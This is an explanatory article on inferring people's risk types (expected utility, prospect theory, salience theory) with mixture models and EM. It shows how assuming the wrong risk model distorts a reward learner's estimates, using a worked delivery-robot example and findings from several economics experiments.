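# Inferring Risk Types in Personalized Reward and Preference Learning

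## Reward models, risky choices and the difference between a parameter and a type

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that estimates what people value from what they choose. A preference learner fits a reward model to choices, comparisons or demonstrations. The reward model is a function that scores each outcome or response by how much a person values it. Companies use reward models to train chatbots, and roboticists use them to teach robots to behave around people.

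Choices between gambles complicate the estimate because they depend on both how much a person likes or dislikes each possible outcome and how they treat the probabilities. Some people weigh outcomes by their stated probabilities, while many others treat a 1% chance of disaster as if it were several times larger. Economists describe these habits with different decision models, and a person's risk type is the class of model they follow. Inferring risk types means using a person's choices to estimate both that class and what the person values.

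### From comparisons to scores

The raw material is usually a pairwise comparison: someone sees two answers to the same prompt, or two paths a robot might take, and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, links the pick to the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(A)$ is the score of option A, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two options have equal scores, each is chosen half the time. An option that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance.

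To fit the reward model, the learner searches for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable, which means maximising the average of $\log \sigma(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}))$ over all the comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) works through the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of features and fitting is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the winner's features and the loser's. A chatbot's features come out of a neural network and mean little to a human reader, but a robot's might be minutes of delay and number of collisions. The ratio of the robot's fitted weights then gives the number of minutes of delay that count as much as one collision.

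Comparisons leave some things open. Adding 10 to every score changes no probability, so the data fix only differences between scores. The unit is arbitrary too. Many versions of the formula include a choice sensitivity $\beta$, which sets how reliably a person picks the option they value more:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(V(A) - V(B))\big)$$

The person almost always picks the option with the higher value $V$ when $\beta$ is large, and chooses almost at random when $\beta$ is near zero. Doubling every value while halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the chatbot version drops $\beta$ and includes its effect in the size of the scores.

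Once the reward model is in place, a second stage trains the chatbot or robot to produce behaviour with a high expected reward.

### Where the assumption about risk comes in

Chance plays no part in a comparison of two finished poems, but the same robot action can end in several ways. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* that standard queries often show people finished trajectories, while real navigation produces a range of possible outcomes. They simulated each robot action 50 times among moving pedestrians in corridors and doorways, and recorded clearance, progress and collisions for every run. To compare two such actions, a learner needs a rule that turns a list of outcomes and probabilities into the single number $V$, and that rule is an assumption about how the person deals with risk.

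Showing people only finished outcomes postpones the assumption to the second stage, where the system maximises an *expected* reward. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) describes the purpose of reward learning as finding a reward function that expresses a person's preferences between lotteries over trajectories, so that an agent which raises the expected reward serves the person better. That works if the person also ranks lotteries by expected reward.

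Lambert's *Lecture 8* traces the justification to a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947. If a person's preferences satisfy four conditions (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), the person chooses as if maximising the expected value of a single utility function. Lambert thinks essentially none of these conditions hold for the preference data that developers collect. Independence, the important condition for risk, requires that an outcome two gambles share make no difference to the choice between them.

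In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) tested independence on 156 money managers, using payoffs that depended on the next day's movement of the Dow Jones index, divided into three bands. In the first problem, one option paid $25,000 in every band, and the other paid $25,000 in the lowest band, nothing in the middle band and $75,000 in the top band. Most managers (68%) chose the sure $25,000. The second problem was identical except that both options paid nothing in the lowest band, and 77% chose the option with the $75,000 payoff. Just over half of the managers chose the sure $25,000 in the first problem and the option with the $75,000 payoff in the second, which is inconsistent with expected utility under any utility function.

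### Two rules for valuing a gamble

Expected utility (EU) gives a gamble with outcomes $x_i$ and probabilities $p_i$ the value

$$V_{EU} = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)$$

where $u$ is the person's utility function. The formula is linear in the probabilities: a rise in the chance of an accident from 0 to 1% costs exactly as much as a rise from 50% to 51%.

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT), the model that Tversky and Kahneman proposed in the same paper, changes both halves of the product:

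$$V_{CPT} = \sum_i \pi_i\, v(x_i - x_0)$$

The function $v$ assigns values to gains and losses relative to a reference point $x_0$. In Tversky and Kahneman's version, a gain of $x$ is worth $x^{\alpha}$ and a loss of the same size is worth $-\lambda x^{\alpha}$. They fitted the model separately to each of 25 graduate students and found a median $\alpha$ of 0.88 and a median $\lambda$ of 2.25, so a loss weighed a little over twice as much as an equal gain.

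The decision weights $\pi_i$ replace the probabilities. They come from a weighting function $w(p)$, and the most convenient form for present purposes is the one-parameter version from Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*:

$$w(p) = \exp\!\big(-(-\ln p)^{g}\big), \qquad 0 < g < 1$$

The curve crosses the diagonal at $p = 1/e$, or about 0.37, for every value of $g$. People who follow the curve overweight probabilities below that point and underweight those above it. The distortion is stronger when $g$ is smaller, and as $g$ approaches 1 the curve straightens into $w(p) = p$.

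"Cumulative" refers to how $w$ determines the weights when a gamble has several possible losses. The weight on a loss is $w$ applied to the probability of an outcome at least that bad, minus $w$ applied to the probability of a strictly worse one. If there is only one possible loss, with probability $p$, its weight is $w(p)$.

### A robot that can take the long way round

Suppose a delivery robot can take a direct route, with no delay but a collision probability of $p$, or a detour, with no collision risk but a certain delay of $m$ minutes. Its user considers a collision as bad as 100 minutes of delay. Assume that both losses are linear, so 20 minutes of delay are exactly twice as bad as 10, and that the reference point is a prompt arrival without a collision, so every other outcome is a loss.

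A user who weighs probabilities linearly values the direct route at $-100p$ and the detour at $-m$, so they accept any detour of up to $100p$ minutes, which is 1 minute at a 1% risk.

If the user instead weights probabilities by Prelec's function with $g = 0.61$, the longest acceptable detour becomes $100\,w(p)$ minutes. For a 1% risk, $-\ln 0.01$ is 4.61, raising it to the power 0.61 gives 2.54, and $e^{-2.54}$ is about 0.079. The user therefore accepts a detour of up to 7.9 minutes. For a 50% risk, $w(p)$ is about 0.45, so the limit is 45 minutes, compared with 50 for a user who weights probabilities linearly.

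| Collision probability | Longest detour, linear weighting | Longest detour, $g = 0.61$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 min | 3.9 min |
| 1% | 1 min | 7.9 min |
| 10% | 10 min | 19 min |
| 37% | 37 min | 37 min |
| 50% | 50 min | 45 min |
| 90% | 90 min | 78 min |

So the weighting user is far more cautious than the linear one about rare collisions and somewhat less cautious about likely ones, although both consider a collision equally bad.

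A route with two possible bad outcomes illustrates the cumulative rule. It has a 1% chance of a collision, which is as bad as a 100-minute delay, and a 9% chance of a 10-minute hold-up. The collision gets the weight $w(0.01) = 0.079$, and the hold-up gets $w(0.10) - w(0.01) = 0.190 - 0.079 = 0.111$. The route is then as bad as 9 minutes of certain delay, compared with 1.9 minutes for the linear weighter.

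Loss aversion doesn't affect these limits because every outcome is a loss, so $\lambda$ multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels. Curvature would affect them. If we replaced linear losses with Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, the limits at a 1% risk would fall to about 5.6 minutes for the weighting user and half a minute for the linear user. We keep losses linear so that the whole gap between the two users comes from $w$.

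Tung and colleagues use the value 0.61 in Prelec's formula for one of their simulated users, but it comes from Tversky and Kahneman, who estimated it for gains and with a different weighting formula. For losses they estimated 0.69, which in their own formula gives a 1% chance a weight of about 0.04, or a 4-minute detour. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers and found a mean sensitivity to probability of 0.68, on a scale where 1 is the EU case. In Prelec's formula, that gives 5.9 minutes. Tversky and Kahneman also vouched for their curve only between 5% and 95%, and warned that people may either greatly overweight very small chances or ignore them. The 7.9 minutes obtained with 0.61 are therefore best read as an illustration towards the high end. The broader result, that a typical weighting user would accept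 a detour of several minutes where a linear weighter accepts one minute, depends much less on the choice of formula.

Real users also choose inconsistently, and the choice sensitivity $\beta$ accounts for this. Suppose both users can take a 4-minute detour to avoid a 1% risk, with $\beta = 0.5$ per minute. The detour is 3 minutes longer than the linear weighter considers worthwhile, but that user still takes it about 18% of the time. It is 3.9 minutes shorter than the longest detour the weighting user considers worthwhile, and that user takes it about 88% of the time.

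### Values, parameters and types

Two users of the robot can disagree about a detour because they value different things. For example, one might ship glassware and consider a collision as bad as 300 minutes of delay. If both users weigh probabilities linearly, the glassware shipper accepts detours three times as long as the other user does at every level of risk.

Two users can also agree about collisions and follow the same decision model but differ in its parameters. At a 1% risk, a CPT user with $g = 0.5$ accepts a detour of up to 11.7 minutes, while one with $g = 0.61$ accepts up to 7.9. A change in values scales all the limits by the same factor, whereas lowering $g$ lengthens the acceptable detour at low risks and shortens it at high ones. Choice sensitivity and $\lambda$ are also parameters. A learner that assumes the wrong decision model can easily infer a difference in values when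 users differ only in these parameters.

The remaining possibility is that the users follow different decision models altogether, and this is what risk type refers to.

EU is a special case of CPT, so the difference between the two models can also be described as a difference in a parameter. When $w(p) = p$, every decision weight equals the stated probability, and CPT reduces to expected utility with $v$ as the utility function. In the route with the hold-up, for example, the weight on the hold-up becomes $0.10 - 0.01 = 0.09$. *Matching Markets meet Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) notes the same reduction for a learning problem with random rewards, where the CPT value is the ordinary expected reward if the weighting function is the identity. Prelec titled one part of his paper "Expected Utility Plus One Parameter". In the robot example, the linear weighter is a CPT user with $g = 1$.

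Although a single number, $g$, separates the types, it still makes sense to speak of types because people's values of $g$ seem to cluster. If $g$ varied smoothly across the population, the label "EU type" would add nothing to a report of each person's $g$. *Risk and Rationality* (Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper, 2010) reports that 20% of subjects weighted probabilities almost linearly and behaved essentially as maximisers of expected value. The paper's method assigned individuals to one group or the other with probabilities close to one. Members of the near-linear group need not have $g = 1$ exactly.

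Measured sensitivity depends partly on how it is measured, not only on the person. In the studies Imai and colleagues pooled, the method used to elicit choices was the best single predictor of the estimated parameters, but all the recorded study characteristics combined explained only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity. Someone who looks like a strong weighter in one set of questions may look milder in another.

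Other types do not lie on the line between EU and CPT. *Risk and Rationality* (Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto, 2021) allows for people who follow salience theory, in which people focus on the circumstances where the payoffs of the two options differ most. The weight on a collision then depends on what the detour would have delivered in the same circumstances, so changing the detour changes the value of the direct route, which does not happen under EU or CPT. No choice of $g$ reproduces this dependence, and neither does a reward model that scores each option separately.

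Economists fit finite mixture models to find out which of these types a population contains and in what proportions. In these models, each person belongs to one of a few unobserved types, and each type has its own parameters.

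## How economists infer which decision model a person follows

Economists cannot observe a person's decision model, so they infer it from the person's choices. Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto did this for 283 people in Lausanne, most of them students, comparing EU, CPT and salience theory. They designed their questions so that each theory predicts a different pattern of answers, which makes their experiment a good example of the whole procedure.

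### Questions on which the theories disagree

Many of the questions are variations on a choice between two lotteries, X and Y, with payoffs in points (100 points were worth one Swiss franc).

| | 33% chance | 66% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X pays | 2,500 | $z$ | 0 |
| Y pays | 2,400 | $z$ | 2,400 |

Both lotteries pay $z$ with a 66% chance, and the experimenters vary $z$. When $z$ is 2,400, Y pays 2,400 for certain, and most people choose Y. When $z$ is zero, most people choose X. This reversal is called an Allais paradox, and many of Tversky and Kahneman's money managers showed it too.

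EU can't produce it, because the shared payoff $z$ cancels out of the comparison.

CPT can produce this switch. For gains, the cumulative rule assigns weights from the best outcome down, so the worst outcome gets the remaining weight. When Y is certain, the 1% chance of getting nothing from X therefore has a weight of $1 - w(0.99)$. In Prelec's formula with $g = 0.469$, the value that Bruhin and colleagues later estimated for their CPT group, this weight is about 0.11, or eleven times the stated probability, which makes X unattractive. When $z$ is zero, X offers a 33% chance of 2,500 and Y a 34% chance of 2,400. These chances have weights of 0.350 and 0.355, which are close enough that the extra 100 points make X the better choice.

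Salience theory explains the reversal differently. In this theory, which Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012) set out in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, people compare the two options state by state, where a state is one combination of what X pays and what Y pays. A larger difference between the two payoffs stands out more, a given difference stands out more when the payoffs are close to zero, and a state where both options pay the same stands out least. If $r_s$ is the rank of state $s$, starting from 1 for the most salient, its decision weight is

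$$\frac{\delta^{\,r_s}\, p_s}{\sum_k \delta^{\,r_k}\, p_k}, \qquad 0 < \delta \le 1$$

With $\delta = 1$ the weights equal the probabilities and the theory reduces to EU. As $\delta$ falls, the salient states take over.

Because the weights depend on pairs of payoffs, a person's choice can depend on how the payoffs of the two lotteries are correlated. Suppose separate dice decide what X and Y pay. When $z$ is zero, the most salient state is the one where X pays 2,500 and Y pays nothing, which favours X. When $z$ is 2,400, the most salient state is the one where X pays nothing and Y pays 2,400, which favours Y. Salience can therefore produce the paradox. Now suppose a single die decides both payoffs, as in the table above. The 1% column is then the most salient state whatever $z$ is, so the person picks the same lottery both times. A CPT follower's choice is the same with one die or two, because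 CPT values each lottery on its own.

| | Paradox with separate dice? | Paradox with one die? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | No | No |
| CPT | Yes | Yes |
| Salience theory | Yes | No |

(The money managers' payoffs all depended on the same movement of the Dow Jones, which is the one-die case. Salience theory therefore can't account for their reversals.)

Bruhin and colleagues asked about nearly every pair of lotteries both ways. They used three levels of payoffs, three sets of probabilities and several values of $z$, and added a second family of questions in which both lotteries' winning chances shrink by the same factor. Varying the payoffs helps to estimate the curvature of utility, and varying the probabilities helps with $g$ and $\delta$. Each person answered 84 or 93 questions in random order, depending on how the screen displayed the lotteries. At the start, everyone drew a sealed envelope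 containing the one question that would count for payment.

Across all participants, the paradox appeared in 28.3% of the possible cases with separate dice and in 16.9% with one die. None of the theories predicts the opposite reversal, so its rate, about 7% in both setups, is a reasonable measure of noise. After subtracting this noise, the paradox was about twice as common with separate dice. Neither CPT nor salience theory alone can explain both numbers. Both theories could be partly true of everyone, or each could be true of some people, and the averages don't distinguish between the two.

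### From a record of choices to a probability for each type

The mixture model starts from the formula for noisy choice in the previous section, with a separate version for each theory. If person $i$ follows model $m$, the probability of picking X over Y in question $t$ is

$$P_m(X_t \succ Y_t) = \sigma\big(\beta_m\,[V_m(X_t) - V_m(Y_t)]\big)$$

where $V_m$ is the value under that model and $\beta_m$ is the type's choice sensitivity. Everyone of the same type shares the same parameters. The probability of a person's whole record $C_i$ under model $m$ is the product over all the options $c_{it}$ that the person actually chose:

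$$f_m(C_i) = \prod_t P_m(c_{it})$$

Suppose the delivery robot's users come in two types, the linear weighter and the weighting user with $g = 0.61$. Both still consider a collision as bad as 100 minutes of delay and have $\beta = 0.5$ per minute. The robot offers each user three detours.

| Offer | Linear weighter accepts | Weighting user accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes to avoid a 1% risk | 18% | 88% |
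| 15 minutes to avoid a 10% risk | 8% | 88% |
| 48 minutes to avoid a 50% risk | 73% | 18% |

Ana refuses the first two detours and accepts the third. The probability of these choices is $0.82 \times 0.92 \times 0.73 = 0.55$ for a linear weighter and $0.12 \times 0.12 \times 0.18 \approx 0.003$ for a weighting user.

Nobody knows Ana's type in advance, so the likelihood of her record is a sum over the types, each multiplied by its mixing weight $\mu_m$:

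$$L_i = \sum_m \mu_m\, f_m(C_i)$$

Fitting the model means finding the mixing weights and type parameters that maximise the sum of $\log L_i$ over everyone in the data. Bayes' rule then gives each person's posterior type probability:

$$\tau_{im} = \frac{\mu_m\, f_m(C_i)}{\sum_k \mu_k\, f_k(C_i)}$$

Suppose 20% of users are linear weighters. After Ana's first refusal, the probability that she is one of them rises to 62%, and after all three answers it is 98%. For Chloe, another user, who accepts all three detours, the probability is 2%. Ben refuses the first detour but accepts the other two. His answers fit neither type well, and his probability is 37%.

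Maximising the likelihood directly is awkward because every parameter appears inside the logarithm of a sum. The EM algorithm gets around this by treating each person's type as missing data. In the E-step, it computes everyone's posteriors from the current parameters. In the M-step, it updates the parameters using those posteriors. The new mixing weight of a type is simply the average posterior:

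$$\mu_m^{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \tau_{im}$$

Each type's new parameters maximise $\sum_i \tau_{im} \log f_m(C_i)$, so Ana counts almost entirely towards the linear type, while Ben counts partly towards both. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

If Ana, Ben and Chloe were the whole sample, the share of linear weighters would rise from 20% to 46% after one round. If the type parameters stayed the same, the next E-step would raise the probability of being a linear weighter from 98% to 99% for Ana and from 2% to 6% for Chloe. Ben's would rise from 37% to 66%, even though his answers hadn't changed. When a person's answers are ambiguous, the posterior depends heavily on the rest of the population.

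Each round of EM leaves the likelihood at least as high as before, but the algorithm climbs to the nearest peak, which may not be the highest. Bruhin and colleagues therefore ran it from a large grid of starting values. One data set in the earlier mixture study by Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper needed stronger measures. The *Supplement to "Risk and Rationality"* (Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper, 2010) describes a version of EM that sometimes jumps at random to a different region, followed by a faster optimiser for the last stretch, because EM slows down badly near the peak. This procedure reached the same estimates from different random starts.

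### Three types in Lausanne

Bruhin and colleagues set aside six questions per person for a later test and fitted the model to the remaining 23,316 choices. In the table, "curvature" is the $\rho$ in the utility function $v(x) = x^{1-\rho}/(1-\rho)$, which is a straight line when $\rho = 0$.

| | EU type | CPT type | Salience type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| People assigned | 80 | 108 | 95 |
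| Curvature $\rho$ | 0.080 | 0.572 | 0.870 |
| Probability weighting $g$ | – | 0.469 | – |
| Salience $\delta$ | – | – | 0.924 |
| Choice sensitivity $\beta$ | 0.010 | 0.302 | 2.756 |
| Choices predicted correctly | 64% | 76% | 83% |

The EU type has almost linear utility, so its members come close to maximising expected payoff. The CPT type distorts probabilities strongly. The salience type has sharply curved utility. With that much curvature, any $\delta$ below about 0.96 produces the paradox in the example lotteries with separate dice, so this type's $\delta$ of 0.924 is low enough even though it looks close to 1.

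The choice sensitivities aren't comparable across columns because each type's utility is in different units. Going from 2,400 points to 2,500 adds about 54 units of utility for the EU type and about 0.11 for the salience type. The share of correct predictions is a better measure of noise, and by that measure the EU type is the noisiest. Comparing expected payoffs alone would predict 61% of its members' choices. The "EU type" may therefore include some people who follow no particular rule and answer somewhat erratically.

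Overall, the fitted model correctly predicts 75% of the choices used to fit it. A single CPT model for everyone reaches 72.7%, so the types improve the hit rate only modestly. They improve the likelihood much more, and the three-type model scores clearly better even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

Nearly everyone's posterior is close to 0 or 1, but this isn't necessarily strong evidence for distinct types, because a long record can produce such posteriors even when the differences between types are small. If one theory makes each answer 10% more probable than its rival does, the odds in its favour after 80 answers are about 2,000 to 1. So a posterior near 1 identifies the best of the candidate theories, which may still fit poorly.

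Adding or removing a candidate theory also seems to change some people's labels, even though their choices stay the same. When Bruhin and colleagues dropped salience theory and fitted only EU and CPT types, the EU type made up 35% of the population, with a curvature of 0.875 and a choice sensitivity of 2.9. These are almost exactly the salience type's numbers from the three-type model. Most of the near-linear group previously labeled EU seems to have moved to CPT, whose share rose to 65%.

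The raw answers offer some support for the three-type labels. People in the EU group showed the fewest paradoxes, at about the same rate with one die as with two. The salience group showed the paradox 2.5 times as often with two separate dice as with one die, and its rate with one die was indistinguishable from the EU group's. The CPT group showed the most paradoxes in both conditions. The theories predict this pattern, although it comes from the same answers used to assign people to the groups.

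### Can the method recover types that are really there?

To check the procedure, Bruhin and colleagues invented populations whose types they knew, simulated their answers to the same questions, and fitted the mixture model to those answers. They did this 1,000 times for each population.

When the simulated types were similar to those in Lausanne, the fit recovered the parameters with almost no bias and put more than 99% of the simulated people in the right group. The researchers then made the types nearly identical by giving everyone the same utility function and choice sensitivity and setting $g = 0.8$ for the CPT type and $\delta = 0.9$ for the salience type. The fit still classified 93% of the EU group, 94% of the salience group and all of the CPT group correctly, but its estimates of the salience type's utility curvature became unreliable.

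Two further simulations violated assumptions of the model. In one, a person's errors were correlated from one question to the next, by up to 0.6. The procedure still classified at least 97% of each group correctly, probably helped by the random question order, which spread the correlated errors over different questions for different people. However, its estimates of choice sensitivity were too low. In the other simulation, people of the same type had different parameters, and the procedure classified at least 95% of each group correctly.

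These results are impressive for a record of about 80 choices, but every simulated person followed one of the three theories, with the right functional forms. The simulations can therefore show only that the questions separate the types if real people belong to them.

### Predicting answers to a different kind of question

The six questions that the researchers set aside provide a harder test. One offered a choice between a 96% chance of 400 points and a 24% chance of 1,600 points, which have the same expected payoff. Each person later valued the two lotteries separately by choosing between each one and a series of sure amounts. Many people pick the safer lottery in the direct choice but then put a higher value on the riskier one, which economists call a preference reversal. EU and the standard version of CPT can explain this only as noise, while salience theory allows it because each lottery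 is now compared with sure amounts instead of with the other lottery.

The researchers excluded 34 people who gave no single clear valuation for at least one lottery. Among the remaining 249, the salience group reversed most often, as predicted. After subtracting reversals in the opposite direction, its net rate was 43%, compared with 33% for the EU group and 26% for the CPT group.

Bruhin and colleagues then regressed people's actual net rates on the rates the model predicted for their types. A slope of 1 would mean that the predicted differences between types were the right size, and the estimate was 0.907. But actual rates were about 27 percentage points higher than predicted for every type, so something like salience apparently affects the EU and CPT groups too. The researchers suspect that weighing a lottery against sure amounts draws attention to the payoffs, while choosing between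 two lotteries draws attention to the probabilities.

The slope also warrants some caution because the predictions take only three distinct values, one per type, and the standard error of 0.241 is consistent with a slope between about 0.4 and 1.4. Across individuals, the predictions explained only 5% of the variation in reversal rates.

The researchers also estimated each person's parameters separately, within the model that the mixture had assigned to them. These estimates did worse than the type averages, with the slope dropping to 0.149 and the explained variation to 2.5%. With about 80 choices per person, the individual estimates were very noisy, and knowing someone's type was more useful than estimating their exact parameters. This is encouraging for a learner that sees only a few choices from each user, although it comes from a single test with six pairs of lotteries.

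### Other populations, other mixtures

The best-known split comes from the earlier study, by Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper, which used three data sets, two from Zurich and one from Beijing, with 448 people in all. Participants stated how much each lottery was worth to them, and the lotteries involved real losses as well as gains. In all three data sets, participants split 80/20 between people who distort probabilities and people who weight them almost linearly. The model also allowed each person a separate level of noise, so people who answered erratically were less likely to be assigned to a group because of noise alone. *Rationality on the Rise* (Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues, 2010) used the same kind of mixture model, with estimates from Beijing.

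The 80% are not all alike. A model with three types produced one near-linear group and two groups of weighters. The weighting slope is 1 for someone who treats probabilities linearly. For gains, it was 0.96 in the near-linear group of men and 0.26 and 0.51 in the other two. Among women, the near-linear group had a slope of 0.78, so the "EU" label fits them fairly loosely. A robot that assumed these users treat probabilities linearly would underestimate how far they go to avoid rare collisions.

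Conte, Hey and Moffatt (2009), in *Mixture models of choice under risk*, found almost the same split in a very different data set. They had only 53 students from the University of York, but each answered 100 questions on each of five separate days, for 500 choices each. Their non-EU type followed rank-dependent utility, which weights probabilities cumulatively as CPT does but has no reference point. The two models are the same for lotteries without losses, like those in York and Lausanne. They estimated this type's share at 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 69% to 91%.

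Dropping the reference point may not worsen a model's fit much, even when choices involve losses. In experiments that included losses, Harrison and Swarthout found that rank-dependent utility described both individual and pooled choices better than full CPT did.

Where Bruhin and colleagues gave everyone of a type the same parameters, Conte and colleagues let the parameters vary from person to person within each type and estimated the distribution. The likelihood of a record then becomes

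$$L_i = \sum_m \mu_m \int f_m(C_i \mid \theta)\, h_m(\theta)\, d\theta$$

where $\theta$ stands for a person's parameters and $h_m$ for their distribution within type $m$. The integral has no convenient solution, so the authors approximated it by averaging over 100 simulated draws of the parameters for each person.

This version is more realistic, but it makes the boundary between the types less clear. In the rank-dependent group, the weighting parameter ranged from about 0.64 to 1.20, and at 1 the model is identical to EU. As Conte and colleagues point out, some members of this group behave almost like EU maximisers, so the share of people who depart from EU is somewhat below 80%. The posteriors were still close to 0 or 1 for everyone except one participant, who was apparently very confused.

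The agreement between the two studies on 80/20 is reassuring, but mixing weights describe only the sample they were estimated from. These samples were mostly students choosing among sums of money, so we should not expect the same shares among users of a delivery robot.

### Assigning people or assigning choices

Harrison and Rutström (2008), in *Expected utility theory and prospect theory*, also fitted a mixture of EU and prospect theory, to 9,311 choices by 158 students in Florida. Their mixing weights have a different meaning, however. They are the shares of *choices* that each theory accounts for, so one person can follow EU in one question and prospect theory in the next. In the formula, the sum over theories moves inside the product over questions:

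$$L_i = \prod_t \sum_m \mu_m\, P_m(c_{it})$$

The choice-level model is sensible if the situation determines which rule a person uses. People might calculate carefully when the numbers are easy and go by impressions otherwise, and the surprisingly high rate of preference reversals in Lausanne suggests that context plays some role. Harrison and Rutström were mainly arguing against the habit of declaring one theory the best for everybody, and the choice-level model is enough for that.

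It is of little use for personalization, because a user's earlier choices don't affect its predictions. If 20% of the robot users' choices follow the linear rule and 80% follow the weighting rule, the predicted probability that a user accepts a 4-minute detour to avoid a 1% risk is $0.2 \times 0.18 + 0.8 \times 0.88$, or about 74%. The prediction is the same for Chloe, who accepted every detour, and for Ana, who has already refused this one. In the person-level model, Ana's record makes her 98% likely to be a linear weighter, and her predicted probability of accepting falls to 20%.

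Harrison and Rutström also warn that the likelihood can be rather flat when each theory has some chance of explaining the same data. Many combinations of shares and parameters then fit about equally well. The person-level model can have the same problem if the questions don't distinguish between the theories or each person answers only a few.

### What a reward learner could borrow

The economists could start from sums of money, but a reward learner would have to estimate both how bad a collision is and how people treat its probability. Four outputs of the person-level model would still be useful to a reward learner.

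The share of each type in the population is the starting point for a new user, because it is the best available guess about their type before they make their first choice.

The type parameters describe how each type of user trades minutes against risk. The learner estimates them from all users' choices together, so it doesn't have to estimate a whole weighting curve from one person's few answers.

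An individual posterior gives the probability that a user belongs to each type, given that user's past choices, and the learner can update it after every choice.

Finally, there is a measure of how ambiguous the classification is. In their working paper, Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper used entropy, which for person $i$ is

$$H_i = -\sum_m \tau_{im} \log_2 \tau_{im}$$

With two types, entropy runs from 0 bits, when the type is certain, to 1 bit, when both are equally likely. Under the original 20/80 mix, Ana's entropy is 0.14 bits and Ben's is 0.95. The robot could plan Ana's routes assuming that she weighs probabilities linearly. It has learned almost nothing about Ben's type from his three answers, and would do better to ask him another question.

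## What goes wrong when one person is given the wrong risk model

In the examples so far, the robot was told that its users consider a collision as bad as 100 minutes of delay. A reward learner that has to infer this number using the wrong risk model can match every choice a user has made and still be off by a factor of eight in its estimate of how much that user minds a collision. This can happen even with unlimited data from a single user, before the learner pools choices across users.

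### One detour, two explanations

Suppose the robot has learned from its offers that a user will accept a detour of up to 7.9 minutes to avoid a 1% risk of collision. The weighting user with $g = 0.61$ has this limit, because they consider a collision as bad as a 100-minute detour and give a 1% chance a weight of 0.079. A linear weighter who considers a collision as bad as a 790-minute detour has the same limit. The robot can't tell these two users apart by making more offers at a 1% risk.

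An EU learner considers only the second explanation, so it infers that the user considers a collision as bad as a 790-minute detour. It then predicts that the user will accept a detour of up to 395 minutes to avoid a 50% risk of collision, but the weighting user would accept only up to 45 minutes.

The opposite mistake is just as large. Suppose the learner assumes that everyone weights probabilities with $g = 0.61$, but a user weights them linearly and considers a collision as bad as losing 100 minutes. This user accepts at most 1 extra minute to avoid a 1% risk. The learner divides 1 by 0.079, the weight it gives a 1% risk, and infers that the user considers a collision as bad as losing about 12.7 minutes. At a 50% risk, it predicts that the user would accept at most 5.7 minutes, when the user would accept 50.

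| Collision probability | Weighting user accepts | EU learner predicts | Linear user accepts | Weighting learner predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.9 min | 0.8 min | 0.1 min | 0.5 min |
| 1% (observed) | 7.9 min | 7.9 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| 10% | 19 min | 79 min | 10 min | 2.4 min |
| 50% | 45 min | 395 min | 50 min | 5.7 min |

Underestimating how bad a collision is for the user is the greater safety concern. If a 10-minute detour would avoid a 50% risk of collision, the weighting learner's robot still drives straight ahead, although its user considers that route as bad as a 50-minute delay. The EU learner's robot instead wastes its user's time, at least when collisions are likely.

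But the EU learner can also make the robot take too much risk. In the top row of the table, its robot runs a 0.1% risk to save one minute, when the user would have given up almost four to avoid it. The problem is worse if the learner's questions were about likely collisions and the robot then faces unlikely ones. From the weighting user's 45-minute limit at a 50% risk, an EU learner infers that a collision is as bad as losing 90 minutes, which is nearly right. It then predicts a limit of 0.9 minutes at a 1% risk, far below the user's 7.9.

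The size of the error depends on how the two weighting functions change between the probability $q$ in the questions and the probability $p$ that the robot faces later:

$$\frac{\text{predicted limit at } p}{\text{true limit at } p} = \frac{\hat w(p)/\hat w(q)}{w(p)/w(q)}$$

Here $w$ is the user's weighting function and $\hat w$ is the one the learner assumes. The collision cost cancels. Raising the risk from 1% to 50% multiplies the weight by 50 under linear weighting and by 5.7 for the weighting user, so both mistakes in the table produce an error of a factor of 8.8 at 50%.

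When $p = q$ the ratio is 1, so a robot that only faces the risk it asked about behaves correctly even though its estimate of the collision cost is wrong. For the same reason, testing the learner on new choices at a 1% risk would not expose the mismatch; the test would have to include choices at several probability levels.

### Simulated users who follow EU or CPT

Tung and colleagues tested both kinds of mismatch in their pedestrian simulation. They summarised each run by five features: the robot's clearance from pedestrians, how far it pushed them off course, its progress, the smoothness of its path and the number of collisions. Fixed weights on these features defined the true reward.

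Simulated users, or "teachers", then compared pairs of actions, each with its 50 simulated outcomes. One teacher followed EU and two followed CPT. The first CPT teacher had Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, and the second had stronger loss aversion ($\lambda = 3$) and stronger probability weighting ($g = 0.5$). An EU learner estimated only the feature weights, while a CPT learner estimated the weights and the CPT parameters together.

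The researchers measured regret on scenes the learners had not seen. Regret is the value lost, by the teacher's standard, when the robot takes the action that the learned model ranks highest instead of the one the teacher would choose. Over five random seeds, each learner had lower regret than the other when the teacher matched its risk model. With CPT teachers, the CPT learner's regret fell steadily with more comparisons, while the EU learner's stayed higher. This fits the arithmetic above, in which more data can't correct a wrong assumption.

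The CPT learner's problem with the EU teacher is less serious than the weighting learner's error in the table. EU is a special case of CPT, so a learner that estimates $g$ can learn that its user weights probabilities linearly, though it needs more comparisons because it has more parameters to estimate. The large error arises when the learner fixes $g$ in advance or has too little data to estimate it.

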